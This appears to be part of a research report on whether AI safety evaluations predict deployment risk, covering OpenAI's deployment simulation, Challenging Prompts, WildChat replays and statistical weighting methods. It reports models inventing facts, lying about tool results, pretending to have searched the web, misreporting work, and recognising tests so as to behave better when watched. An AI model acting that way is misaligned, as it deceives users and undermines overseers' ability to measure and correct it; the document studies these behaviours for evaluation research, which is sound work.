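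Microsoft also measured how often its products failed in use. *Our protection metrics September results* (2013) reported that 0.17% of its customers had encountered a missed threat or an infection that month, or roughly 255,000 of the about 150 million computers running its products. This figure is a share of customers rather than of malware files, which is why it is far below the 9.9% of test files that Microsoft missed. It is also probably too low, since Microsoft could count only the threats that its software eventually detected.

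Companies that sell AI guardrails filter the prompts that people send to real products, so they could publish how common each kind of attack is and weight their test results accordingly. Because these companies have a commercial interest in the results, an independent laboratory would need to check both the data and the weighting formula.

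## Tests of safety scores against behaviour after release

To find out whether a test predicts deployment risk, researchers must make a forecast from it and then measure the same behaviour in real use. Outsiders can rarely do this because the conversations are private. Williams and colleagues did it at OpenAI with two sets of test items: a random sample of real conversations, and Challenging Prompts, a collection of prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company uses Challenging Prompts in its system cards and launch decisions, so their predictive accuracy matters.

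### How deployment simulation works

In this method, called deployment simulation, the new model writes the next reply to a random sample of recent user messages from real conversations. An automated audit then searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet. For each known kind, a grading model labels the replies under fixed instructions, and the share it labels as bad is the forecast. After release, the team runs the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compares the two rates.

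The team tracked 20 behaviours for GPT-5.4. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the others were kinds of deception or shirking, such as inventing facts or lying about a tool's results.

Williams and colleagues publicly registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but the day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

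### Predicting whether a behaviour will become more common

Challenging Prompts cover nine of the behaviours, all of them disallowed content, which gives 27 cases over three releases. In 13 of these, the rate in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of the 13, and Challenging Prompts in 7.

Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts concern extremism. Every model passed all the extremism prompts, so the test was saturated and showed no change, which the team counted as a miss. Meanwhile, the rate of extremist content in real use rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 turns, fell to 0.8, and then rose to 4.6.

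However, the simulation's success on extremism rests on very little data. It forecast the same rate for all three new models, 1.3 per 100,000, which amounts to only a few replies. It got the directions right only because its figures for the older models were slightly lower or higher than that. Without extremism, the simulation scores 9 out of 10 and Challenging Prompts scores 7 out of 10, a gap that chance could easily produce.

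In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and Challenging Prompts 9 times, so neither did much better than chance. Only four of the 13 larger changes came from the blind GPT-5.4 study. The simulation got all four right and Challenging Prompts got two.

### Predicting how common it will be

OpenAI does not treat the failure rate on Challenging Prompts as the failure rate in real use. GPT-5.4 failed 16.9% of the prompts about graphic violence and 6.7% of those about sexual content, but in real use sexual violations were eight times as common as violent ones. The test overstated the rate about 1,200-fold for violence and 60-fold for sexual content, so dividing both test rates by the same number would not correct both.

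To give Challenging Prompts a fair chance, Williams and colleagues fitted a separate conversion for each category:

log(rate in use) = α × log(share of Challenging Prompts failed) + β

They estimated α and β from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, then used GPT-5.4's test result to get a forecast. The table compares the forecasts with the rates measured after release, all per 100,000 turns. The last column gives the rate for the previous model, GPT-5.2.

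| Category | Measured | Simulation | Challenging Prompts | Previous model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 92.1 | 53.9 | 88.7 |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 36.5 | 47.6 | 56.0 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 25.1 | 18.6 | 17.9 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 23.7 | 25.0 |
| Graphic violence | 13.7 | 11.5 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 12.3 | 7.9 | 6.6 | 7.2 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 12.0 | 0.7 | 13.3 |
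| Extremism | 4.6 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Self-harm | 3.7 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 5.1 |

The simulation came closer than Challenging Prompts in six of the nine categories, and a one-sided test of the average difference gave p = 0.047. The p-value was 0.135 with the forecasts from before release and 0.006 with the blind forecasts. After seeing the outcomes, Williams and colleagues found an error in their Challenging Prompts estimates. Correcting it raised the p-value to 0.047, which made their own method look worse. They write that the final result should not count as confirmatory.

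Forecasts from Challenging Prompts had the largest proportional errors in categories where GPT-5.4 failed none of the prompts. GPT-5.4 failed no prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, so the fitted line gave a forecast of 0.7 per 100,000, one sixteenth of the true rate. The same thing happened with extremism.

The large miss on sexual content has a different cause. Among the three earlier models, those that failed more of the sexual-content prompts produced less disallowed sexual content in use, so the fitted line linked a worse test result to better behaviour. GPT-5.4 did worse on the test, so the formula forecast an improvement in use, but its behaviour in use also got worse. Violent wrongdoing showed the same reversed order among the earlier models. With only three models, this pattern could easily be chance, and the fitted line is a weak basis for any forecast. Some of the poor result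 may therefore come from the conversion of test scores into forecasts rather than from the prompts.

### The forecast that nothing will change

The simplest forecast is that the new model will misbehave at the same rate as the last one. The simulation was more accurate than this forecast for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but it was not better on average (p = 0.66).

The average depends heavily on a few behaviours. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how probable it made the observed counts, so an error on a common behaviour can worsen the score more than a proportionally much larger error on a rare one. The simulation forecast 127 invented facts per 100,000 turns, and the measured rate was 322. This 2.5-fold error worsened the score more than the largest proportional error, which was 21-fold. That error was on calculator hacking, where the model uses its browser tool as a calculator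 while behaving as though it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 and the measured rate was 35.2.

However, the simulation forecast 198 lies about tools, close to the measured 207, while the no-change forecast, which reuses the previous model's rate, was only 65. The simulation is more accurate than the no-change forecast on average if one leaves out invented facts, but much less accurate if one leaves out lying about tools. Because removing one behaviour out of 20 can change the result, it can't settle which forecast is better.

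In this one release, the no-change forecast, which reuses the previous model's rates, also estimated rates better than Challenging Prompts, a collection of past failures. Williams and colleagues don't report this comparison, but it follows from the scores they give for the nine shared categories. The no-change forecast was also closer when the columns of the table are added up. Its total was 18% too low, compared with 24% for the simulation and 39% for Challenging Prompts.

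Williams and colleagues stress the behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where the simulation beat the no-change forecast in 8 of 11 cases. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because a no-change forecast is by definition wrong by at least that factor in those cases. A developer also can't know before release which behaviours will change that much. Still, a developer needs to know before release if a new model will be worse, and a no-change forecast can never predict that. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reported the 12 of 13 and 7 of 13 as percentages but left out the no-change comparison and the 21-fold miss.

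### How much weight the comparison can bear

The 27 cases come from nine categories measured three times, so they aren't independent. All the conversations come from one company's chat product, and its researchers designed the method, ran it and judged the results. Public registration limited how much they could adjust after the fact, and they published their errors, but a replication by another developer would add more than further analysis of the same releases.

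The measured rates also differ from the true rates because graders make mistakes. The same graders labelled the simulated and real replies, so their mistakes can make the forecast look more accurate than it was. A grader that wrongly flags one safe reply in 10,000 adds about 10 per 100,000 to both rates, which is nearly as much as the whole measured rate for non-violent wrongdoing. As an example of such mistakes, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) traces a poor score on the company's hate prompts to requests to translate hateful text, which its policy allows.

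OpenAI chose Challenging Prompts based on past failures, not on how well they separate models, so the result doesn't carry over directly to suites chosen to separate models. Such a suite might leave some categories without a forecast. For example, all the models passed the extremism prompts, so an evaluator choosing prompts that separate models would have dropped every one and had no forecast for extremism.

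### Where the simulation went wrong

A forecast like this can fail because people start using the new model differently, or because the simulated conditions differ from the real ones. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer its own real traffic again in simulation after release. Any difference between those replies and the original ones must come from the simulation, apart from sampling noise.

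Most of the largest errors had this cause, including the one on calculator hacking. With a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. The team suspects that its software for generating replies differed from the version that serves users, and says it has since fixed the mismatch. Across all the releases, OpenAI puts the median error at 1.5-fold and the worst errors at roughly ten times that.

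The rate of a typical behaviour varied more from week to week under a single model than between successive models, partly because people's use of the model changed and partly because OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions. This variation helps explain why small changes between models were so hard to predict.

The overall correlation between forecast and measured rates, 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, is less impressive than it sounds because some behaviours are about a hundred times as common as others. Any forecast that gets their rough order right will have a high correlation, and the no-change forecast also mostly gets that order right.

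The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour has had one success. Williams and colleagues found that it would have caught calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, before release. But they already knew what they were looking for, and catching one fairly common behaviour is little evidence of how well the audit would find others. For GPT-5.4, an audit of real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. OpenAI adds that in these experiments the method couldn't measure anything rarer than about one message in 200,000.

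Later forecasts have been harder to check. In the GPT-5.5 card, published in April 2026, OpenAI forecast that about 56 of every 100,000 turns would violate its harassment policy. In the GPT-5.6 card, published in July, it forecast 8.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol and found no significant difference in harassment between the two models, so the estimate for GPT-5.5 must have fallen several-fold in three months. OpenAI said it had changed the simulation too much to fairly check the GPT-5.5 forecasts against real use. It did report a median error of 1.2-fold when GPT-5.5 answered its own traffic again, but that tests only how realistic the simulation is, not whether it can forecast a new model's behaviour.

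### When models recognise a test

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than it would in use. OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that such awareness had already influenced the results of alignment tests, which check whether a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. If models do behave better when tested, a test can underestimate how often they misbehave in use, even if its items are well chosen.

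Williams and colleagues measured this for GPT-5.2 in three ways. They showed complete conversations to a separate copy of the model and asked it whether each was a test. They searched the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before answering, for statements that someone was testing its alignment. They also searched it for any reasoning about how the model's work would be graded or monitored, which they call metagaming.

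| Source of conversations | Classed as a test when asked | States that it is being tested | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

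The first column shows whether the model can recognise a test when asked, often from obvious cues such as an exam-style question. It doesn't show that the model was considering this while working on the problem. On the AIME mathematics problems, the model almost never reasoned about the grading, although nearly every problem was recognisable as a test.

The scheming figures also combine 15 tests with very different results, and most of the conversations came from one test, about sabotaging a safety evaluation. In that test, the model stated 44% of the time that it was being tested, and it engaged in metagaming 96% of the time. In another test, which asked questions about scientific literature, it did neither. An evaluator can therefore write artificial scenarios that don't prompt a model to reason about being tested, though when asked, the model still recognised nearly all of these scenarios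 as tests.

Test recognition is unlikely to explain why Challenging Prompts forecast badly. Those prompts come from real conversations, and OpenAI says that tests drawn from production traffic don't have this problem. The recognition experiment did not include Challenging Prompts, though, so nobody has published a recognition rate for them. The more likely causes are the selection of the prompts and the weak conversion to rates. For invented scenarios such as the blackmail test, both selection and recognition could distort the result, and a low failure rate could understate the risk.

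Even simulated deployment may not stay hard to recognise, especially for agents. An agent's work depends on files and services that change, and running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. OpenAI therefore has another model imitate the tools. In the first experiments, which used about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI staff, a judge asked to pick the real run from a pair chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. When the imitating model had a copy of the code, the original conversation and records of past tool use, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected of a perfect imitation.

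For GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the figure was 42.6%. Astra's chain of thought showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of 54,218 simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from a mix of models. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. To check whether awareness explained the difference, OpenAI left out tasks in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test, and the gap remained. That is reassuring, but the check misses cases where a model notices a test without writing it down.

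Some of this awareness may have causes other than poor imitation. In a forum discussion of the study by Williams and colleagues, one reply said that tool errors and unexpected file changes can make a model suspect it is being tested even in real use.

The company Apollo Research also tested Astra, using scenarios designed to reveal deception and sabotage. Astra mentioned being tested in its reasoning in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it was allowed to think. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment, given this awareness and the short time Apollo had for testing.

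### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside evaluators, who can't replay OpenAI's traffic, can use public conversations from WildChat instead. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, had five OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 WildChat conversations. They then compared the rates of 19 behaviours in these replies with the rates in real ChatGPT use.

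The forecasts were rough but informative. On average, they were within about a factor of three of the real rates for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Across all five models, 95% were within a factor of 11. In the main study, Williams and colleagues found an average error of 2.44-fold with WildChat and 1.75-fold with recent OpenAI conversations. Using WildChat, they also correctly predicted which of two models would show more of a behaviour 64% of the time, which is better than chance but less accurate than a buyer choosing between two models would want.

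These results are surprisingly good for such old data. The WildChat conversations took place in 2023 and 2024 with much weaker models, and users knew that the transcripts would become public. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting. The replayed conversations still produced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at roughly the rate seen in use, although the behaviour didn't exist when people wrote the prompts. A representative sample can evidently reveal failures that its collectors did not have in mind.

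Errors in the WildChat forecasts were about 37 times as large for six behaviours that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agents, such as misreporting completed work or promising to work in the background, as for the rest. Since 95% of all the forecasts were within a factor of 11, a few very large errors probably account for most of that difference. The comparison used ChatGPT traffic, which contains far less agent work than traffic from OpenAI's coding product, so WildChat forecasts may be even less accurate for that product.

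Outsiders face a further obstacle because companies seldom let them see a model's full chain of thought. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error on misalignment rose only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. But the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, where the grader needs to know what the model believed.

### Why ordinary chats and extreme scenarios gave the same ranking

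Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare four companies. They collected replies from 15 of the companies' models to 10,000 prompts and used GPT-5.4 to flag any apparent misalignment. They compared the resulting ranking with published results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates artificial conversations to find serious misbehaviour, such as deception or resistance to oversight.

Eleven models appeared in both sets of results. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.973 and placed 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. They agreed this closely even though one set of items consists mostly of short, everyday chats and the other of long, invented scenarios aimed at dangerous behaviour.

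Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for why the two methods agree, and don't know which is right. One is that everyday chats reveal a broad safety trait that also governs how a model behaves when the stakes are high. If so, evaluators could learn a lot about dangerous behaviour from ordinary conversations. The more cautious explanation is that Petri's overall score mostly reflects ordinary failures, such as inventing facts or complying too readily. In that case, both methods measure general quality, and neither ranking would show much about rare, serious misbehaviour. Comparing the rankings on Petri's most serious failures alone would help to decide between the two explanations.

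Sheahan and Carroll's result also calls for caution because they took the Petri results from a published chart and inferred the names of unlabelled models from their release dates. Models improved over time on both measures, which may explain part of the agreement. The judge was an OpenAI model and may favour other OpenAI models. A second judge ranked the models in almost the same order, but it was also an OpenAI model and could share that preference.

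Whichever explanation is right, the result is evidence against the idea that changing the items must change the ranking. But the agreement is between two tests, and Sheahan and Carroll had real usage rates only for OpenAI's models. They ranked these five models separately for each behaviour, and the average correlation between WildChat and real use was 0.57. This is far below 0.973, though with only five models the correlation for each behaviour is very uncertain.

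Other safety tests agree much less. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compares three benchmarks for agents on the same 18 models. R-Judge tests whether a model can recognise unsafe behaviour in records of an agent's actions, InjecAgent tests resistance to instructions hidden in what an agent reads, and AgentHarm tests whether a model carries out harmful tasks. The median correlation between measures from different benchmarks was only 0.22. A model that recognises unsafe behaviour in another agent may still act unsafely itself, so which model looks safest depends largely on the benchmark an evaluator chooses.

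The same study shows how small samples can mislead. One measure from R-Judge had a correlation of −0.64 with the AgentHarm safety score across seven models, which looked like a trade-off between two kinds of safety, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models.

### Other evidence from real use

OpenAI has also reported a benefit from tests based on past failures. After an unreleased model for long tasks caused incidents inside the company, staff paused its use and built adversarial tests from what had gone wrong. OpenAI found that improving the model's results on those tests led to safer behaviour in production. This is compatible with the poor forecasts from Challenging Prompts, since fixing a fault doesn't require knowing how often it occurs. But the company also changed the model's training and monitoring, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the tests.

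Most other attempts to connect scores with real use don't check the result against what happened after release. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, for example, estimates exposure from WildChat but doesn't make this comparison.

No published study seems to have forecast deployment rates from a subset chosen with item response theory. Both *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* and Spagliardi and colleagues check only whether results from the subset agree with the full benchmark. A developer with usage data could test such forecasts by choosing one set of items that separate models well and another of the same size at random, converting both scores to rates in the same way, and comparing the forecasts with rates after release. Estimating how well each item separates models takes responses from dozens of models, but these could be any public models, and only the models in the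 forecast would need measured rates after release.

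## Ways to estimate risk from a selected set of items

Pollsters who interview extra people in a small region count each of those answers for less when they estimate a national result. Evaluators can correct a safety suite in the same way if they know each item's inclusion probability. They weight each failure by one over that probability:

estimated failure rate = (1/N) × sum of (fᵢ / πᵢ)

N is the number of situations in the population, and the sum runs over the tested items. For each item i, fᵢ is 1 if the model failed and 0 if it passed, and πᵢ is the item's inclusion probability. If an item had a 1 in 8,000 chance of selection, a failure on it represents 8,000 failures in use. Horvitz and Thompson published this estimator in 1952. It is unbiased, meaning its average over many random draws of the suite equals the true rate.

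### When weights can undo the selection

Suppose an evaluator draws 100 prompts at random from each of the three kinds of risky request that the invented models A and B receive. The table shows the expected results.

| Kind of request | Requests | Weight per failure | A's failures | A, weighted | B's failures | B, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 800,000 | 8,000 | 2 | 16,000 | 4 | 32,000 |
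| Elaborate jailbreaks | 10,000 | 100 | 60 | 6,000 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Hard for both models | 190,000 | 1,900 | 20 | 38,000 | 20 | 38,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | | 82 | 60,000 | 34 | 71,000 |

The weighted totals give failure rates of 6.0% for A and 7.1% for B, which are the true rates.

If the evaluator had dropped the requests that are hard for both models, those requests would have an inclusion probability of zero, and the suite would contain no failures on them to weight. The weighted sums would come to 2.2% for A and 3.3% for B. The models would be in the right order, but both rates would be far too low. No choice of weights could correct them, because the remaining results don't show how often the models fail on the missing requests. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, prove that a grouped estimate like the one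 in the table is unbiased however the evaluator divides the population, as long as the suite includes at least one item from every group.

Unbiased estimates can still be imprecise. With 100 prompts per group, the standard errors are about 1.4 percentage points for A and 1.7 for B, so a sample could easily show the 1.1-point gap reversed. If the two models' failures are independent, the evaluator would need roughly 1,550 prompts per group to make the gap's margin of error smaller than the gap.

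Dividing the items better among the groups improves the estimate. The statistician Jerzy Neyman's rule is to make the number of items from each group proportional to the group's size multiplied by the standard deviation of its results. For a 300-item test of model A, the rule gives about 174 routine requests, 118 hard ones and 8 jailbreaks. The jailbreaks separate the two models best but contribute least to an estimate of the overall failure rate. But if a failure on a jailbreak did 100 times as much harm as any other failure and the evaluator wanted to estimate total harm, the same rule would give about 217 jailbreaks out of 300 items.

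Evaluators can also use weights to correct for unintended selection. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) rewrote benchmark prompts in different writing styles. The success of a rewrite depended on the question's difficulty, so the new set could contain too many easy questions. To correct for this, the researchers sorted the original prompts into ten groups by difficulty and weighted each group by its share of the original benchmark.

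Many safety suites can't be corrected this way. A prompt that a red-teamer invented has no known inclusion probability. In a collection of past failures, every conversation that earlier models handled well has an inclusion probability of zero. If a new model fails in those conversations, reweighting the old failures won't reveal it.

### Testing likely failures more often

An evaluator who can judge only a few hundred responses wants to focus on the items the target model is likely to fail. In *active testing*, a model that takes little compute to run predicts which items those are. The evaluator picks them more often, then weights the results to correct for the uneven sampling. If one item is ten times as likely to be picked as another, a failure on it counts a tenth as much.

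Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, applied this to text classification. They gave a small language model a few labelled examples and used its predictions to choose test items for models up to ten times its size. This typically reduced the error in estimated performance by 25% to 50% compared with random sampling. The method did badly in one case, which they traced to many wrong labels in the dataset.

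When Liu and colleagues adapted this method to models that write out their answers, it did no better than random sampling on any of four benchmarks. The cheap model was often confident about items on which the target was uncertain. The method seldom picks such items, so it gives each one it does pick a huge weight, and a few of them can dominate the estimate. Liu and colleagues instead had the cheap model answer each question ten times, sorted the questions into five groups by how much the answers disagreed, and sampled from every group. With 70 judged answers, this reduced the mean squared error by up to 28%, which makes a typical error about 15% smaller. On average, it needed 23% less judging to reach a given precision.

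These gains are modest, and the benchmarks test knowledge rather than safety. Active testing might help more on safety tests, where most randomly chosen items produce no failure. But a surrogate model that overlooks a kind of harm would also distort the estimate more there, because a single unexpected failure could receive an enormous weight.

The best way to pick items also depends on the aim. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella, 2026) compared 13 selection strategies on 17 models that classify computer code. Selecting items by the model's uncertainty was best for finding failures early, while selecting them using the model's internal representation of the code gave more reliable estimates of accuracy. The results varied a lot between tasks. Some statistical sampling methods made the estimates more robust without systematically finding fewer failures,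 so evaluators don't always have to choose between the two aims.

### How engineers estimate crash rates

Engineers who test automated vehicles have the same problem in a more extreme form. American drivers travelled about 99 million miles for each fatal crash in 2013, so a test fleet could drive for years without seeing one. Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, studied crashes that happen when a slower car cuts in ahead. They took 403,581 lane changes recorded on real roads and worked out how often drivers leave gaps of each size. They then simulated traffic in which dangerous cut-ins were much more common, and multiplied each crash by

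probability of that cut-in on real roads / probability of that cut-in in the simulation

This technique is called *importance sampling*. If a dangerous cut-in is 1,000 times as common in the simulation as on the road, a crash that follows it counts as a thousandth of a crash. The estimated crash rate converged after about 4,000 simulated miles, while ordinary simulated driving needed about 47 million.

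Zhao and colleagues contrast their method with worst-case testing, in which engineers search for the situations that a vehicle handles worst. This can expose a weakness, but it ignores how likely those situations are, so the researchers conclude that it doesn't provide enough information about real-world risk and may not be a fair way to compare designs. The same is true of a suite made of the most effective jailbreaks.

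Like weighting groups, importance sampling has a coverage condition, which here means that every cut-in that could cause a crash must have some chance of appearing in the simulation. It also becomes much less efficient as the number of variables grows, a problem when simulating hours of traffic with hundreds of vehicles. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, avoided this by letting nearly all the simulated traffic behave normally and making only selected vehicles drive dangerously at selected moments. The accident rates remained unbiased, and the tests were several orders of magnitude faster. An evaluator might similarly simulate long conversations that are ordinary except for one or two risky turns.

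All of this depends on knowing how people normally drive. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* treats a realistic model of ordinary traffic as a prerequisite for testing in simulation. AI developers could use their logs to build a comparable model of ordinary chatbot use.

### Rare responses to the same prompt

A model's responses to one prompt vary, so a prompt that looks safe after one try may still occasionally produce a harmful response. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 undisguised harmful requests to several small models. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave its most likely response. When they sampled 10,000 responses to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful response.

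They then used importance sampling to estimate these small probabilities. They altered the model so that it gave harmful responses more often, sampled from the altered version, and weighted each harmful response by how likely the original model was to produce it. The estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer responses. Rewording a request without changing its meaning could shift the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one prompt is a poor guide to risk in deployment.

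An altered model may also fail in different ways from the original. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) trained a model to write more secure code and estimated how often it still wrote insecure code, in some cases only a few times in 100,000. On one task, the trained model had 21 known failures, but none of those programs appeared among the altered version's failures. Reweighting could not account for the missing programs, and the estimated failure rate was only 1.3% of the true rate.

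Reichherzer and colleagues' own method instead measures how quickly failures become rarer as the alteration is reduced, and extrapolates back to the original model. It came within a factor of three of the true rate for 37 of 41 targets, though one estimate was eight times too low and another five times too high. The experiments covered one 8-billion-parameter model and short pieces of code. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample from the original model, unaltered, and shift their effort towards partly written responses that seem likely to end in harm.

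The number of responses to sample per prompt depends on which risk is being estimated. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) compares five responses per prompt with 150 on AIR-Bench, using the model Qwen 2.5 7B. The share of unsafe responses barely changed, from 7.50% to 7.54%, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe response roughly doubled, from 771 to 1,554. A few responses per prompt are therefore enough to estimate an average failure rate, and any further sampling is better used to test more prompts. But an evaluator needs many responses per prompt to estimate what a persistent user could obtain.

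### What a clean result can rule out

If a model fails with probability p on each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after n trials with no failures. For the 520 prompts in AdvBench, the limit is 0.57%, or about one in 174, so passing every prompt can't rule out a failure rate of one in 1,000. Kaur calculates that a model with that rate would pass all 520 prompts 59% of the time. The evaluator would need about 3,000 prompts to bring the chance of a perfect score below 5%.

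Even these upper limits are too low when many prompts are variations on a few templates. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts count as only about 274 independent prompts, and the upper limit roughly doubles to 1.1%. The limit also applies only to the population the prompts came from. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. The benchmark prompts may be closer to real attacks, but there was no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

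Kaur also compares the clean result with a single failure in 520. The table shows the factor by which each result multiplies the odds that the failure rate is the one in the left column rather than half that rate.

| Failure rate | No failures in 520 | One failure in 520 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 1 in 200 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.97 | 1.95 |

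Kaur correctly concludes that, for rates above about one in 750, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure. In the top two rows, however, a single failure is also evidence for the lower rate, because we would expect a model with the higher rate to fail about five times in the first row and three in the second. For rarer harms, one failure nearly doubles the odds that the model has the higher rate, and no number of passes can prove that a model is incapable of the behaviour.

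### Separating safe from unsafe models

A test provides evidence about safety only if safe and unsafe models are likely to get different results. Kaur's hypothetical campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, so if a model withstands it, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. If the campaign instead succeeds against 85% of safe models, withstanding it five times reduces the odds by a factor of only 7.6. If it succeeds equally often against both, the result provides no evidence. The attack success rate against unsafe models is 90% in all three cases, so that rate alone doesn't determine how much a pass lowers the odds that a model is unsafe.

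Choosing items to estimate risk differs from choosing items to separate models on a leaderboard, because an item's value as evidence of safety depends on how a dangerous model would respond, and the models being compared may not include one. Suppose every current model refuses a request for help with a nerve agent, but a deliberately unsafe model complies nine times in ten. The item is useless for ranking the current models, but a refusal is good evidence that a new model doesn't share the unsafe model's fault. A request in garbled English may separate the current models well but still be weak evidence of which ones are dangerous.

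To measure this kind of separation, evaluators need a reference model known to be dangerous, much as a medical laboratory checks a test on a sample known to contain the disease. Kaur notes that developers routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests catch them. Even with such a model, a new model that recognises the test may behave better than the reference model did. Evaluators will find it even harder to establish how often a campaign succeeds against acceptably safe models.

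Kaur works for a security vendor, and such companies benefit from a conclusion that favours skilled attack campaigns over large prompt sets. But anyone can check the arithmetic, and it also counts against vendors that advertise high attack success rates without testing a safe model for comparison. Kaur also warns that an expert who sends 100 prompts, adapting each one to the last response, has run one trial rather than 100.

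### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

A chatbot may answer billions of requests, while its developer can test perhaps a few thousand. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to bridge that gap by measuring how close each prompt comes to producing a failure, instead of only whether it does. For each prompt they estimated the probability p that the model's response shows the behaviour. They converted it to a score,

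score = −log(−log p)

and plotted the highest scores against the logarithm of how rare such prompts are. For many kinds of data, extreme value theory (the mathematics of maxima) predicts that the points at the top will fall close to a straight line. Jones and colleagues fitted a line to the ten riskiest prompts and extended it to larger numbers of prompts.

For example, suppose an evaluator tests 1,000 prompts and finds that the riskiest prompt in 100 produces a failure 0.01% of the time and the riskiest in 1,000 does so 0.1% of the time. On this line, the riskiest in 10,000 would produce a failure about 0.6% of the time and the riskiest in 100,000 about 2%.

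Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on Anthropic models, using generated prompts that asked how to make 19 dangerous substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. The average error on a logarithmic scale was about 50-fold, so some misses were very large. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of about 250-fold.

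In most of these tests, the researchers measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes much less compute than sampling and judging whole responses. A smaller experiment with sampled responses had an average error of only about 1.5-fold. But in all cases, the "deployment" prompts came from the same generator as the test prompts. The method assumes that test prompts and real requests come from the same distribution, which is false for a suite chosen for spread or past failures. If an evaluator has already picked the riskiest 1,000 prompts from a million, the worst of them is a one-in-a-million prompt, and treating it as one in 1,000 would greatly overstate the risk.

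Forecasts from a few extreme results can also be unstable. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, measured how quickly very toxic responses become rarer as toxicity increases. With 2,000 prompts, perturbing a model's inputs seemed to have a large effect on this rate. With 30,000 prompts, the effect was about 30 times smaller, even though the fit to the smaller sample had passed a standard check. Zhou studied a different quantity from Jones and colleagues, and after a correction to the toxicity scores, the results were consistent with the type of curve Jones and colleagues assume. The concern about small samples still applies to a line fitted to ten points.

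### A suite in two parts

These results suggest that a developer who wants both to estimate risk and to find weaknesses should build a suite in two parts.

The representative core is a random sample of real use. The developer can sample rare topics more heavily to get enough items on them, as long as every group has some items and a recorded inclusion probability. The core stays the same from one model to the next, except that the developer updates the weights and adds items as use changes. It keeps the items that every model passes and those that every model fails. An outside evaluator can build a rougher core from public conversations and published estimates of use.

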